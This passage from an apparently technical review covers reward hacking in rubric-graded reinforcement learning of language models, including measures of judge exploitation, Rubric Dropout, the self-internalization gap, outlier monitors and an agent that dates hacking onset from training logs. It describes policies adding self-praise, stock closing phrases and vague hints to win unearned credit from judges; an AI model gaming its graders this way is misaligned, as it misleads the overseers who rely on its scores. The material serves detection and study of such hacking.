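Even the policies trained with the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, the reference score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% at step 250, then fell to 36.0% at step 450. In science, it rose from 30.2% to 35.7%, then fell to 35.3%. These declines are smaller than the roughly 4 points that 300 prompts can reliably detect, but the medical run's HealthBench scores also fell after peaking at step 200.

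The rate also rose with larger policies. The team repeated the medical run with the weak judge on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model. The rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, although these policies reached higher reference scores.

### How the rate can rise without more exploitation

The exploitation rate is a ratio, so it also rises when real gains run out. Suppose the judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight early in training, and 16 of those credits (40%) are wrong. Later it newly credits only 20, and 13 (65%) are wrong. The rate rises by 25 percentage points even though wrong credits fall from 16 to 13, because deserved credits fall more sharply, from 24 to 7.

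Random judge errors can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues separate the judge's biases from its noise in their equation for the judge's score. A policy can learn to exploit a bias but not pure noise. Noise still affects the exploitation rate, because a criterion that the judge credits by accident at one checkpoint probably received no credit at the previous one.

Take 100 criteria of equal weight, a panel that makes no mistakes, and a training judge that gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong, with fresh errors at every checkpoint:

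| | Policy still learning | Policy no longer changing |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met at the previous checkpoint | 20 | 30 |
| Criteria met now | 30 | 30 |
| Expected new credits, deserved | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Expected new credits, wrong | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Exploitation rate | 39% | 70% |

The rate rises from 39% to 70% even though the policy isn't exploiting the judge. The example exaggerates the effect, because real judges repeat many of their errors and real policies learn more slowly (the medical policy's reference score rose by about 5 points in its first 50 steps). But it shows that a high rate, or even a rising one, doesn't establish exploitation without support from another measure.

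In the example, random errors add the same amount of wrong credit at every checkpoint, so the training reward stops rising when the policy stops learning. In the runs with the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the reference score did not, which noise of a constant size can't explain. The growing gap between the two and the rising rate are together good evidence that these policies exploited their judge, and much stronger evidence than the starting levels of 39% and 63%.

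A developer can measure how much noise contributes to the rate by sampling two sets of answers from the same checkpoint and computing the rate as if they came from successive checkpoints. Any new credit in the second set is due to chance, either in the judge or in the sampling. It also helps to report the weight of deserved and wrong new credit separately. Rates are comparable only between pairs of checkpoints that are the same distance apart, because a longer interval contains more real learning but about the same amount of noise.

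Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they require the panel's rejection to be unanimous. The rates are lower bounds if the panel never unanimously rejects a criterion that the answer meets, but their comparison with experts doesn't support that assumption.

### Which mistakes the judges made

To find out why the judges gave wrong credit, Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 cases from the four runs. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's explanations, then wrote one sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce. The team grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, each with two subtypes, and a smaller model classified the cases. In the table, the shares for incomplete lists and substituted concepts were calculated by subtraction from the published totals, and the examples are invented.

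| Kind of error | Subtype | Share | Example of wrong credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction (36.0%) | Missing part | 32.9% | "Names the risk and an alternative": the answer names only the risk |
| | Incomplete list | 3.1% | "Names three side effects": it names two |
| Implicit content (34.6%) | Inferred claim | 17.9% | "Advises asking a pharmacist": it says to check that the tablets are safe |
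| | Missing support | 16.6% | "Explains why ibuprofen raises blood pressure": it gives no reason |
| Imprecise matching (29.4%) | Substituted concept | 8.3% | "Recommends paracetamol": it recommends naproxen |
| | Topic only | 21.1% | "States the maximum dose": it says to follow the packet |

Fan and Yoon use the term "vacuous credit" for a related error, in which the judge gives a high score to an answer that lacks the required information or action.

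The judges made the most common error despite an explicit instruction in the grading prompt to accept a criterion only if the answer met all of its parts, with an exception for lists of examples. The judge prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) contains a similar rule. Since the instruction was not enough, splitting compound criteria into separate items is a more promising fix.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the errors reflect basic limits of grading by rubric. The similarity could also arise because both training judges come from OpenAI, or because the shared rubrics gave them the same opportunities for error. The instructions to GPT-5.4 also asked for descriptions without subject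 matter, which could make different mistakes look alike. If the proportions are stable, a developer can use errors found early in training to predict which criteria the policy will exploit later.

### Rubric Dropout

These measures can also show whether a change to the reward reduces exploitation. Yang and colleagues tested Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Their idea is that a policy can't rely on a trick for satisfying one criterion if that criterion often doesn't count. All answers in a rollout group face the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable:

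$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here m_k is 1 if criterion k counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. At least three criteria always remain.

If a step leaves out criterion B, for instance, a vague hint about other painkillers earns nothing, but neither does naming a real alternative. On average, dropout leaves the relative influence of each criterion unchanged and only adds noise. With independent omissions, the variance it adds to an answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

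$$f(1-f) \sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

where f is the fraction left out and δ_k is the answer's verdict on criterion k minus the group's mean verdict. An answer that leads by 2 points on a single criterion gets four times as much added variance as one that leads by half a point on each of four. Dropout should therefore slow down tricks aimed at one criterion more than broad improvement. By the same reasoning, it would do little against a trick that earns wrong credit on many criteria at once, such as briefly mentioning every topic. Yang and colleagues offer the variance argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

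The policies were Qwen3 models of three sizes, trained on RubricHub's medical and science prompts. Both judges regularly graded their answers to prompts from other collections, which for science meant ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, the largest medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap between the two grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% at step 600.

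The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600, in per cent, for runs that left out no criteria, about 30% or about 50%:

| Field and policy size | Reference score: none / 30% / 50% | Overclaim: none / 30% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 40.4 / 38.9 / 37.2 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 47.1 / 45.9 / 41.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 57.6 / 53.2 / 55.3 |
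| Science, 8B | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 | 37.3 / 29.8 / 29.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 | 46.7 / 40.3 / 43.4 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 48.3 / 45.4 / 44.1 |

Overclaiming was lower in every dropout run but still at least 29%. Peak reference scores were similar with and without dropout, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. This benefit would not have been visible in the training reward, which for the 8B medical policies averaged 98.0% without dropout and 97.6% with half the criteria left out.

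The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest, from 23.2% to 26.2% for the 4B policy, comes from a single run, and a second run with the same settings reached only 23.1%, no better than the run without dropout. The science results are stronger, since all six dropout runs beat their baselines, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. But truncation may explain part of the science decline. Late in training, every answer from the policy without dropout reached the length limit, so some may have lost content when they were cut off.

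Leaving out 60% of the criteria lowered the 8B medical policy's reference score to 27.7%, half a point below the run without dropout. Giving more weight instead to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most lowered the score to 27.0% and produced the highest overclaim of the 8B medical runs, at 42.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game.

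They also tried leaving out similar criteria together. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, independent dropout removes both a quarter of the time, while treating them as one block removes both half the time. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout on the reference score in all six combinations of field and size. The 2.8-point difference is for the 4B medical policy, which had two runs of each kind. It comes from the later pair of runs; in the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

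### Created or inherited failures

The exploitation rate excludes credit that the policy already had at the previous checkpoint, so that wrong credit from before training doesn't count against training. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, but look at whole answers. They trained models that are given an image and a request, and must answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Simple programs computed the training rewards. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then labelled each answer from the trained models as hacking, such as a needless refusal, or not hacking.

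The team reports two rates. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of all answers with the hacking label. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share among answers that earn more reward than the starting policy's answer to the same request:

$$\text{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}), \qquad \text{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid R_{\text{trained}} > R_{\text{start}})$$

One reward depended only on whether the model refused or answered, and favoured refusal in doubtful cases. The RHR was 42.6% for the smallest model (2 billion parameters) and 18.3% for the largest (32 billion). Adding credit for words shared with a reference answer reduced these rates to 25.5% and 11.9%. In all four cases the NRFR exceeded the RHR, which Yao and colleagues interpret as proof that training creates failures.

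Neither rate shows whether training created the failures, because neither accounts for whether the starting policy's answer was already a failure. Suppose the starting policy needlessly refuses 30 of 100 harmless requests, and training only makes those refusals shorter. Their reward rises because the team's rewards subtract 0.01 per word. Suppose the reward also rises for 30 of the 70 good answers. The NRFR is then 30/60, or 50%, and the RHR is 30%, but training has created no failures. A high NRFR shows that the reward favours failures, which helps a developer decide whether to repair it. To find out whether training created failures, the developer also has to label the starting policy's answers, then count how many good answers became failures and how many failures became good.

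The team's direct comparisons come closer to this. The large model also scored each pair of starting and trained answers from 0 to 10. With the reward that ignored content, the smallest model's answers got worse by 0.98 points on average, and 54.9% of the largest model's answers got worse. With the improved reward, the largest model's answers got better by 0.22 points on average, but 26.4% still got worse.

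Yao and colleagues also tested whether checking an answer against the image would reduce reward hacking. When a program checked answers by matching keywords, the smallest model's RHR on the safety task rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. When a judge model checked answers to questions about charts, the RHR fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that such checks help only when the grader is reliable. This is plausible, but the two tests used different tasks. The same Qwen3-VL-235B model also judged the chart answers during training and measured the hacking, so the policy may simply have learned which answers that model scores highly.

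### Measuring the effect of self-praise

A developer who knows which trick a policy uses can measure how much reward that trick earns. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model trained to predict what a computer environment, such as a terminal, would return after a given action. A judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the rubric reward was five times the average score. The policy learned to add self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", to its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

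The team responded in three ways:

- Programs checked some predictions and awarded 0 or 25 points. The reward combined the judge's score with this result in a ratio of 9 to 1.
- The judge's instructions required an exact match wherever the correct output was fully determined, so self-praise there earned nothing.
- Software extracted the prediction from the policy's output, so that the judge never saw the policy's reasoning or any praise in it.

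The first measure may be weaker than it seems. If the ratio describes a weighted sum, a response that fails the program's check loses 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points. Self-praise that raises each of the judge's five scores by 1 adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, more than offsetting the loss. The Qwen Team doesn't report how often self-praise occurred or how much reward it added, so the effect of each countermeasure is unknown.

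*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much reward answers get for claiming to be correct or to comply with the rubric. Software searches the answers for phrases that make such claims. A judge, Qwen3-32B, then regrades the flagged answers with instructions not to reward the claims alone. For criteria about content, it must quote supporting text from the answer. The new score combines these verdicts using the original weights, and the drop from the original score estimates the reward due to the claims.

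Stricter instructions can also lower the scores of answers without self-praise, so a developer should regrade some of those for comparison. If flagged answers lose 12 points and the others lose 5, about 7 points are plausibly due to the self-praise. A more direct test is to delete the self-praise and have the original judge regrade the answer, since nothing else has changed. Both methods depend on the initial search, which will miss self-praise in words that nobody thought to look for.

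## Detecting when hacking begins without a reference panel

The exploitation rate requires verdicts from several strong judges at every checkpoint. Some developers can't afford the judges or can't send their data to outside models, and others want to know between measurements whether a run has gone wrong. All of them can look for cheaper warning signs in the policy's own probabilities, in the internal representation of a reward model, or in the logs of the run.

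The KL divergence from the starting policy takes even less extra computation, because GRPO's drift penalty already uses it, but it is a poor warning sign of hacking. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that it adds up all departures from the starting policy without distinguishing between them. A policy can therefore adopt a flattering tone while the divergence barely changes, and a large divergence may reflect successful learning.

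### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

At each checkpoint, the developer puts the rubric for each evaluation prompt into the policy's instructions and samples several answers. The policy then scores the probability of each answer twice, once with the rubric in its instructions and once with only the prompt. Let ℓ_cond(o) be the average log-probability per token of answer o with the rubric, and ℓ_prompt(o) the average without it. For N prompts and K answers to each, the self-internalization gap is

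$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \big[\, \ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{cond}}(o_{ij}) \,\big]$$

The team used 300 prompts with 10 answers each. They instructed the policy to follow the criteria closely without mentioning them, and to stay truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood.

Suppose the policy names an alternative and the maximum dose whenever it sees the ibuprofen rubric. At the start of training it seldom does so unprompted, so those passages are improbable without the rubric. The averages might develop like this:

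| Checkpoint | Log-probability with rubric | Without rubric | Gap | Typical token's probability without the rubric, relative to with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.40 | 67% |
| Step 200 | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.15 | 86% |
| Step 400 | −0.45 | −0.70 | −0.25 | 78% |

The gap narrows until step 200 as the policy learns to cover the rubric's content unprompted, and then it widens again. A developer who used the gap as a stopping rule would keep the checkpoint from step 200.

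With its sign reversed, the gap is an estimate, per token, of the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(\cdot \mid x, C)\;\|\;\pi_t(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where C is the rubric for prompt x. Both distributions come from the same checkpoint. A KL divergence is never negative, so Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the gap is at most zero in expectation. Strictly, this guarantee applies to the log-probability of whole answers. Averaging per token gives short answers more influence, so a slightly positive gap is possible and need not indicate a bug.

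### How closely the gap followed the reference score

Within each of the four runs from the previous section, the gap correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap peaked midway and then levelled off or reopened with the weak judge, while it kept closing until the final checkpoint with the strong judge. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Any two quantities that rise for most of a run will correlate highly, even if nothing connects them. The position of the peak is a better test, but a window of 100 steps on either side covers about two fifths of a 475-step medical run. The medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy allow a closer comparison:

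| Policy size (parameters) | Peak of the gap | Peak of the reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14 billion | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| 32 billion | Step 325 | Step 400 |

Stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the reference score by at most 0.13 points, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training reward's peak. Even a 0.13-point loss is too small to detect reliably with 300 prompts. In the largest policy's run, step 400 was also the last checkpoint, so the gap peaked before the reference score had stopped rising. This was a false alarm, although stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the score very little.

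The gap could also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse until they resembled those written without it. To rule this out, the team had the panel grade answers written with the rubric at ten checkpoints of both weak-judge runs. These answers scored between 75% and 83% in medicine and between 65% and 69% in science, always at least 32 points above answers written without the rubric. Even the untrained medical policy scored 75% when it was given the rubric, so it could already satisfy most of the criteria.

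The growing length of the answers does not explain the results either. If longer, more formulaic answers closed the gap, it should have closed most where answers grew most. In medicine, answers grew more with the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stopped closing with the weak judge.

### What the gap can't show

The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal a missing criterion. Suppose training has taught the policy to claim falsely that food cancels ibuprofen's effect on blood pressure. None of the rubric's four criteria concerns false claims, so the claim's tokens probably have similar probabilities with and without the rubric in context, and they add almost nothing to the gap. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though judges who compared whole answers without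 the rubric preferred the starting policy's.

The gap doesn't identify judge errors either. A policy that learns to earn credit with vague hints may move away from the explicit answers it would write with the rubric, which would widen the gap again. But the gap also stops closing when a policy has learned all it can from an accurate judge. A widening gap is therefore a better warning than a flat one, and both are reasons to run a panel measurement at that checkpoint. Measuring the gap takes 3,000 sampled answers per checkpoint and two probability calculations for each, but no judge calls.

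### Outliers in a reward model's representation

Before a reward model produces a score, it turns the answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. If hacked answers have unusual representations, a developer can detect them by counting outliers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that this works when the reward model has learned to discard information that doesn't help it predict human preferences. Their model, InfoRM, learns a representation S that maximises

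$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

Here X is a pair of answers, Y is the human preference between them, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours information that predicts the preference, the second penalises other information about the answers, and β sets the balance between the two.

To look for outliers, the developer first runs the starting policy's answers through InfoRM and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their representations. For a later answer with representation s, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

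$$d^2 = (s - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

This measures the distance from the mean relative to how much the starting answers vary in each direction. Take a representation with only two numbers, which vary independently around 0 with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1:

| Representation | Ordinary distance from the mean | d² | Probability of a value at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 0.05) | 2.00 | 4.25 | 12% |
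| (1.0, 0.40) | 1.08 | 17.0 | 0.02% |

The second answer is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but far more unusual, because the starting answers hardly vary in the second direction. The probabilities come from the chi-squared distribution, which d² follows if the starting representations are normally distributed. Miao and colleagues count an answer as an outlier if its probability is below 1%, and track the share of outliers during training, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

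About 1% of the starting policy's own answers should be outliers under this rule. The actual share may be higher, because the team removes extreme starting answers before estimating μ and Σ, which narrows the estimated normal range. A developer should therefore measure this share on a fresh batch of answers from the starting policy.

The team tested four policies on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as hacked if they showed patterns such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. These answers had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. In policies trained on an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Those runs used InfoRM only as a monitor, so in principle it can monitor policies trained on a different reward. The ordinary reward model's representation was less useful because its outliers didn't reliably correspond to hacked answers.

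However, an outlier isn't necessarily a hack, because successful training also produces answers that the starting policy would rarely write. GPT-4's labels covered only a few familiar patterns, and the study didn't include rubric-based training. To monitor a rubric-based run, a developer would need preference data and a separately trained InfoRM. That reward model might discard the property that the policy exploits if the property didn't affect preferences in its training data.

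Miao and colleagues also add a penalty to the reward for large Mahalanobis distances, which keeps MOP low. But once the policy is trained to keep these distances small, a low MOP is no longer independent evidence that the policy is healthy. Evidence that the penalty works has to come from other measures, such as the team's use of GPT-4 to compare whole answers.

Other detectors use internal representations too. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes an auditor network that learns from a reward model's second-to-last layer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses the language model's own activations, the numbers it computes while writing. It subtracts the average activations for normal answers from the average for hacked ones to get a direction, and a new answer is suspicious if its activations lie far along that direction. The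 study derived its directions from coding tasks and used them to reduce hacking in natural-language tasks as well. The method was designed to correct a finished model's behaviour in use, so the results do not show how well these directions would identify when hacking begins during training.

### An agent that reads the logs

The third warning sign appears in the answers saved during training. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask if you have more questions" looks harmless, but the phrase becomes suspicious if it rises from 2% of answers at step 50 to 80% at step 150. Wang and colleagues, whose equation separates quality, bias and noise, built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to find such changes. RHDA is a language model with tools for reading logged answers, counting patterns, running Python code it writes and keeping track of hypotheses. It has access to the training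 step, prompt, answer, total reward and rubric.

In its successful searches, the agent first compares answers from early, middle and late in training. It then proposes a shortcut, such as a stock closing phrase, and counts how often the shortcut occurs at different steps. It looks more closely at the period in which the shortcut becomes common, then reports an onset step with supporting evidence. If the evidence supports no hypothesis, the agent is supposed to finish without raising an alarm.

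Testing such a detector requires runs where we know when hacking began. In an ordinary run, an alarm at step 300 could be prompt, 200 steps late or false, and a reference panel gives only a noisy estimate of when quality peaked. Wang and colleagues therefore created runs with a known bias in the reward.

### Planting a bias to fix the onset

Their test environment is called CHERRL, short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a second judge checks for a planted feature. The policy trains on the combined reward

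$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. "Clean" means only that this score lacks the planted bonus. The clean judge is still a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and may have biases of its own. When two of the authors graded answers from 24 sampled training steps, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

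The team planted four biases, one per run:

- lexical: particular words or stock phrases, such as "empower" or "feel free"
- tone: blessings or polite closing remarks
- self-praise: claims that the answer is good or meets the requirements
- format: a fixed three-part structure

They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks, for a total of eight settings.

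The team defines the onset of hacking using two signals, each averaged over five steps. The first is the average difference between the biased and the clean reward. This equals α times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so the thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that match fixed text patterns for the shortcut, with thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. Each of the 12 possible pairs of thresholds gives a candidate onset, the first step at which both signals meet their thresholds. The team takes the most frequent candidate as the reference onset, choosing the earlier step in a tie, and uses the full range of candidates to indicate the uncertainty.

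Suppose the first signal crosses its thresholds at steps 60, 62 and 65, the second crosses its thresholds at steps 70, 73, 76 and 80, and neither drops back. The second signal then determines every candidate, so each of its four steps occurs three times. The tie rule picks step 70, with a range of 70 to 80. In five of the six hacking runs, the reference onset was also the earliest candidate, so in those runs it marks when the shortcut first became noticeable under the loosest thresholds.

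The two signals aren't independent, because answers with the shortcut tend to fill the high-scoring group. An answer needs a biased reward of at least 0.99 to qualify, so one with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 instead of 0.99. As a further check, five authors labelled the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 answers from four runs, without knowing the training step. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so people can recognise the shortcuts consistently, but this doesn't confirm that each reference onset is at the right step.

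### When hacking began and what it cost

Hacking occurred in six of the eight settings:

| Training task | Planted bias | Reference onset | Range of candidates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
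| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy produced these features too rarely to encounter the bonus.

After training, the team tested the policies on HealthBench or on IFBench, a benchmark for instruction following:

| Policy | Trained on VerInstruct, tested on IFBench | Trained and tested on HealthBench |
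|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Lexical bias | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise bias | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Format bias | 27.3 | No hacking |
| Tone bias | No hacking | 43.2 |

All six hacked policies did worse than the policy trained without a planted bias. The lexical and tone policies on HealthBench still beat the starting policy, so by this score those two runs would not count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

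A general benchmark could have missed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, while the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The team suspects that the benchmark's judge also favors some of the planted features.

### Which biases the policy finds early

Wang and colleagues explain the different onsets by how often each shortcut occurs in good answers before hacking begins. They call an answer successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Let p be the share of successful answers that contain the shortcut during the first 60 steps, and q the share of unsuccessful ones. The odds ratio is

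$$\text{OR} = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

The odds ratio is below 1 when the shortcut is rarer in successful answers. If 10% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of successful ones do. Training that favours successful answers then discourages self-praise at first, but it doesn't discourage a shortcut that is equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers.

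The mechanism is plausible, and biases with lower odds ratios did tend to have later onsets. But six runs are few, and the rank correlation of −0.83 falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The team also reports that the pattern holds for other bonus sizes, but its own figures don't support this:

| Bonus, α | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio, onset | Lexical on HealthBench: odds ratio, onset |
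|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88, step 316 | 0.79, step 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86, step 301 | 0.91, step 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95, step 262 | 0.87, step 70 |

With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the format bias had the higher odds ratio but was found much later. Odds ratios from only the first 30 steps ranked the two biases in the wrong order at all three bonus sizes. A developer can use the odds ratio as one clue to which biases might be exploited early, but not to predict when exploitation will begin.

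The onsets would also vary if the team repeated the runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes, and defined the onset as the first step at which at least half the answers exploited a loophole. For eight training set-ups, they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five repeats. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and a prediction from a single run would be even less reliable. The difference between steps 91 and 116 in CHERRL could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between steps 68 and 478 is far too large for that.

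### Why the format bias grew slowly

In every hacking run without the format bias, the share of answers with the shortcut rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the onset. With the format bias, the share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The team tested whether the policy found this structure hard to produce. They asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to write answers with each feature, and the biased judges checked 300 attempts per feature. The policy succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical feature, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. A policy can't exploit a bias faster than it learns to produce the favoured feature, so the lower success rate for format fits the slow growth. However, only one hacking run had a format bias, and something else about that task might also have slowed the growth.

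### How well the log-reading agent found the onset

Wang and colleagues tested RHDA on the six hacking runs, without showing it the clean reward, the bonus or the reference onsets. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with two fixed monitors. The fixed monitors examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's reasoning, and judged each step separately. The distances in the table are totals over all runs in which the detector raised an alarm:

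| Detector | Runs missed | Steps from the reference onset | Steps outside the candidate range | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | 11 | $0.05 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | 20 | Not reported |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 0 | 269 | 86 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 0 | 274 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 0 | 420 | 329 | $0.46 |
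| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217 | 172 | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees rewards | 3 | 300 | 255 | $0.003 |

RHDA's best version was off by an average of 20 steps per run. Most of this error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, though 383 was still within the candidate range. Claude Code did worse with the same underlying model, so RHDA's specialised tools and search procedure seem to help. The fixed monitors missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, probably because a polite closing remark doesn't look suspicious at any single step.

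The study can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate because every test run contained hacking. The two settings in which hacking did not occur could have served as controls. Some of the early alarms suggest that false alarms could be a problem for general coding agents. Claude Code with Haiku placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench 302 steps too early and attributed it to longer answers. With Opus, it placed the format onset 180 steps too early.

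An accurate onset estimate doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis either. RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B missed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench by only one step, but it described the shortcut as a format template. A developer acting on that description would repair the wrong part of the judge's instructions.

The agent also read each log after the run had finished, so it could see the late stage, when the shortcut was widespread, and search backwards for its beginning. During training it would have only the log so far, in which the shortcut might still be rare. The results therefore show that the agent can date the start of hacking in retrospect, but they don't show how soon it would detect hacking during training.

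### Whether planted biases stand for natural ones

CHERRL's biases are simpler than most of the judge errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Each CHERRL run has a single planted bias, the bonus is all or nothing, and text patterns can identify the shortcut. A judge without a planted bias may give credit for an incomplete list in one answer and for a recommendation that another never states, with no phrase in common. Wang and colleagues leave combinations of biases to future work and acknowledge that subtler hacking may need richer comparisons or human auditors.

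The bonus is also large. Adding 0.5 to answer 1 in the original ibuprofen group would raise its reward from 0.625 to 1.125 and move it from third place to first, whereas wrong credit for the alternative adds only 0.25. The bonus may also be detectable in the rewards that the agent sees. Unless the software caps the sum at 1, a reward above 1 proves that the answer earned the bonus. Rescaling all the rewards in a run by the same factor doesn't invalidate this proof.

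The planted runs are therefore a minimum test. A detector that misses an obvious, heavily rewarded phrase is unlikely to catch a subtle judge error, but one that finds the phrase may still miss the error.

### Planting a bias in one's own judge

A developer can make the test more realistic by planting an error that the training judge already tends to make. For the ibuprofen rubric, a second judge could look for answers that hint at other painkillers without naming one. The software would then credit those answers with meeting criterion B, adding 0.25 to the reward. Giving this credit to only a random half of them would imitate a judge that errs inconsistently. The logs should store the clean verdict and the planted credit separately, but the policy should train only on their sum.

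The policy must occasionally produce the feature before training, or training will never reinforce it. With 16 answers per rollout group, about 1.6% of groups will include an example if 0.1% of answers contain the feature, and about 56% will if 5% do. The developer can measure this rate on the starting policy's answers and choose another feature if it is too low. The rate won't determine the onset, though, since Deng and colleagues found that policies with a higher initial hacking rate could take longer to reach onset.

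Before running any detector, the developer should fix the rule that defines the onset, then repeat the planted run with several random seeds. The test also needs runs without the planted credit. Ideally, these would use a judge and rubric that a panel has found reliable on those runs, because a detector that raises an alarm there may have found a natural bias rather than raised a false alarm. Two clean runs without an alarm are not enough, because the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. With ten such runs, it could still be as high as 26%.

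To test a detector as a live alarm, the developer can run it on the log up to step 50, then up to step 100, and so on. The developer can then record how long after hacking begins the detector first responds. At RHDA's reported price, 20 such passes cost about a dollar. The same runs can test the self-internalization gap and MOP, which Wang and colleagues did not include. The gap may change little in response to planted self-praise, because a policy that has learned to praise itself will probably do so whether or not it sees the rubric.

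## Finding unscored behaviours that training has changed

Neither the training reward nor a reference score based on the same rubric can reveal a change in behaviour that the rubric doesn't score. To find such changes, a developer has to examine the answers without the rubric, either by comparing whole answers or by searching for particular differences.

### Compare the answers with and without the rubric

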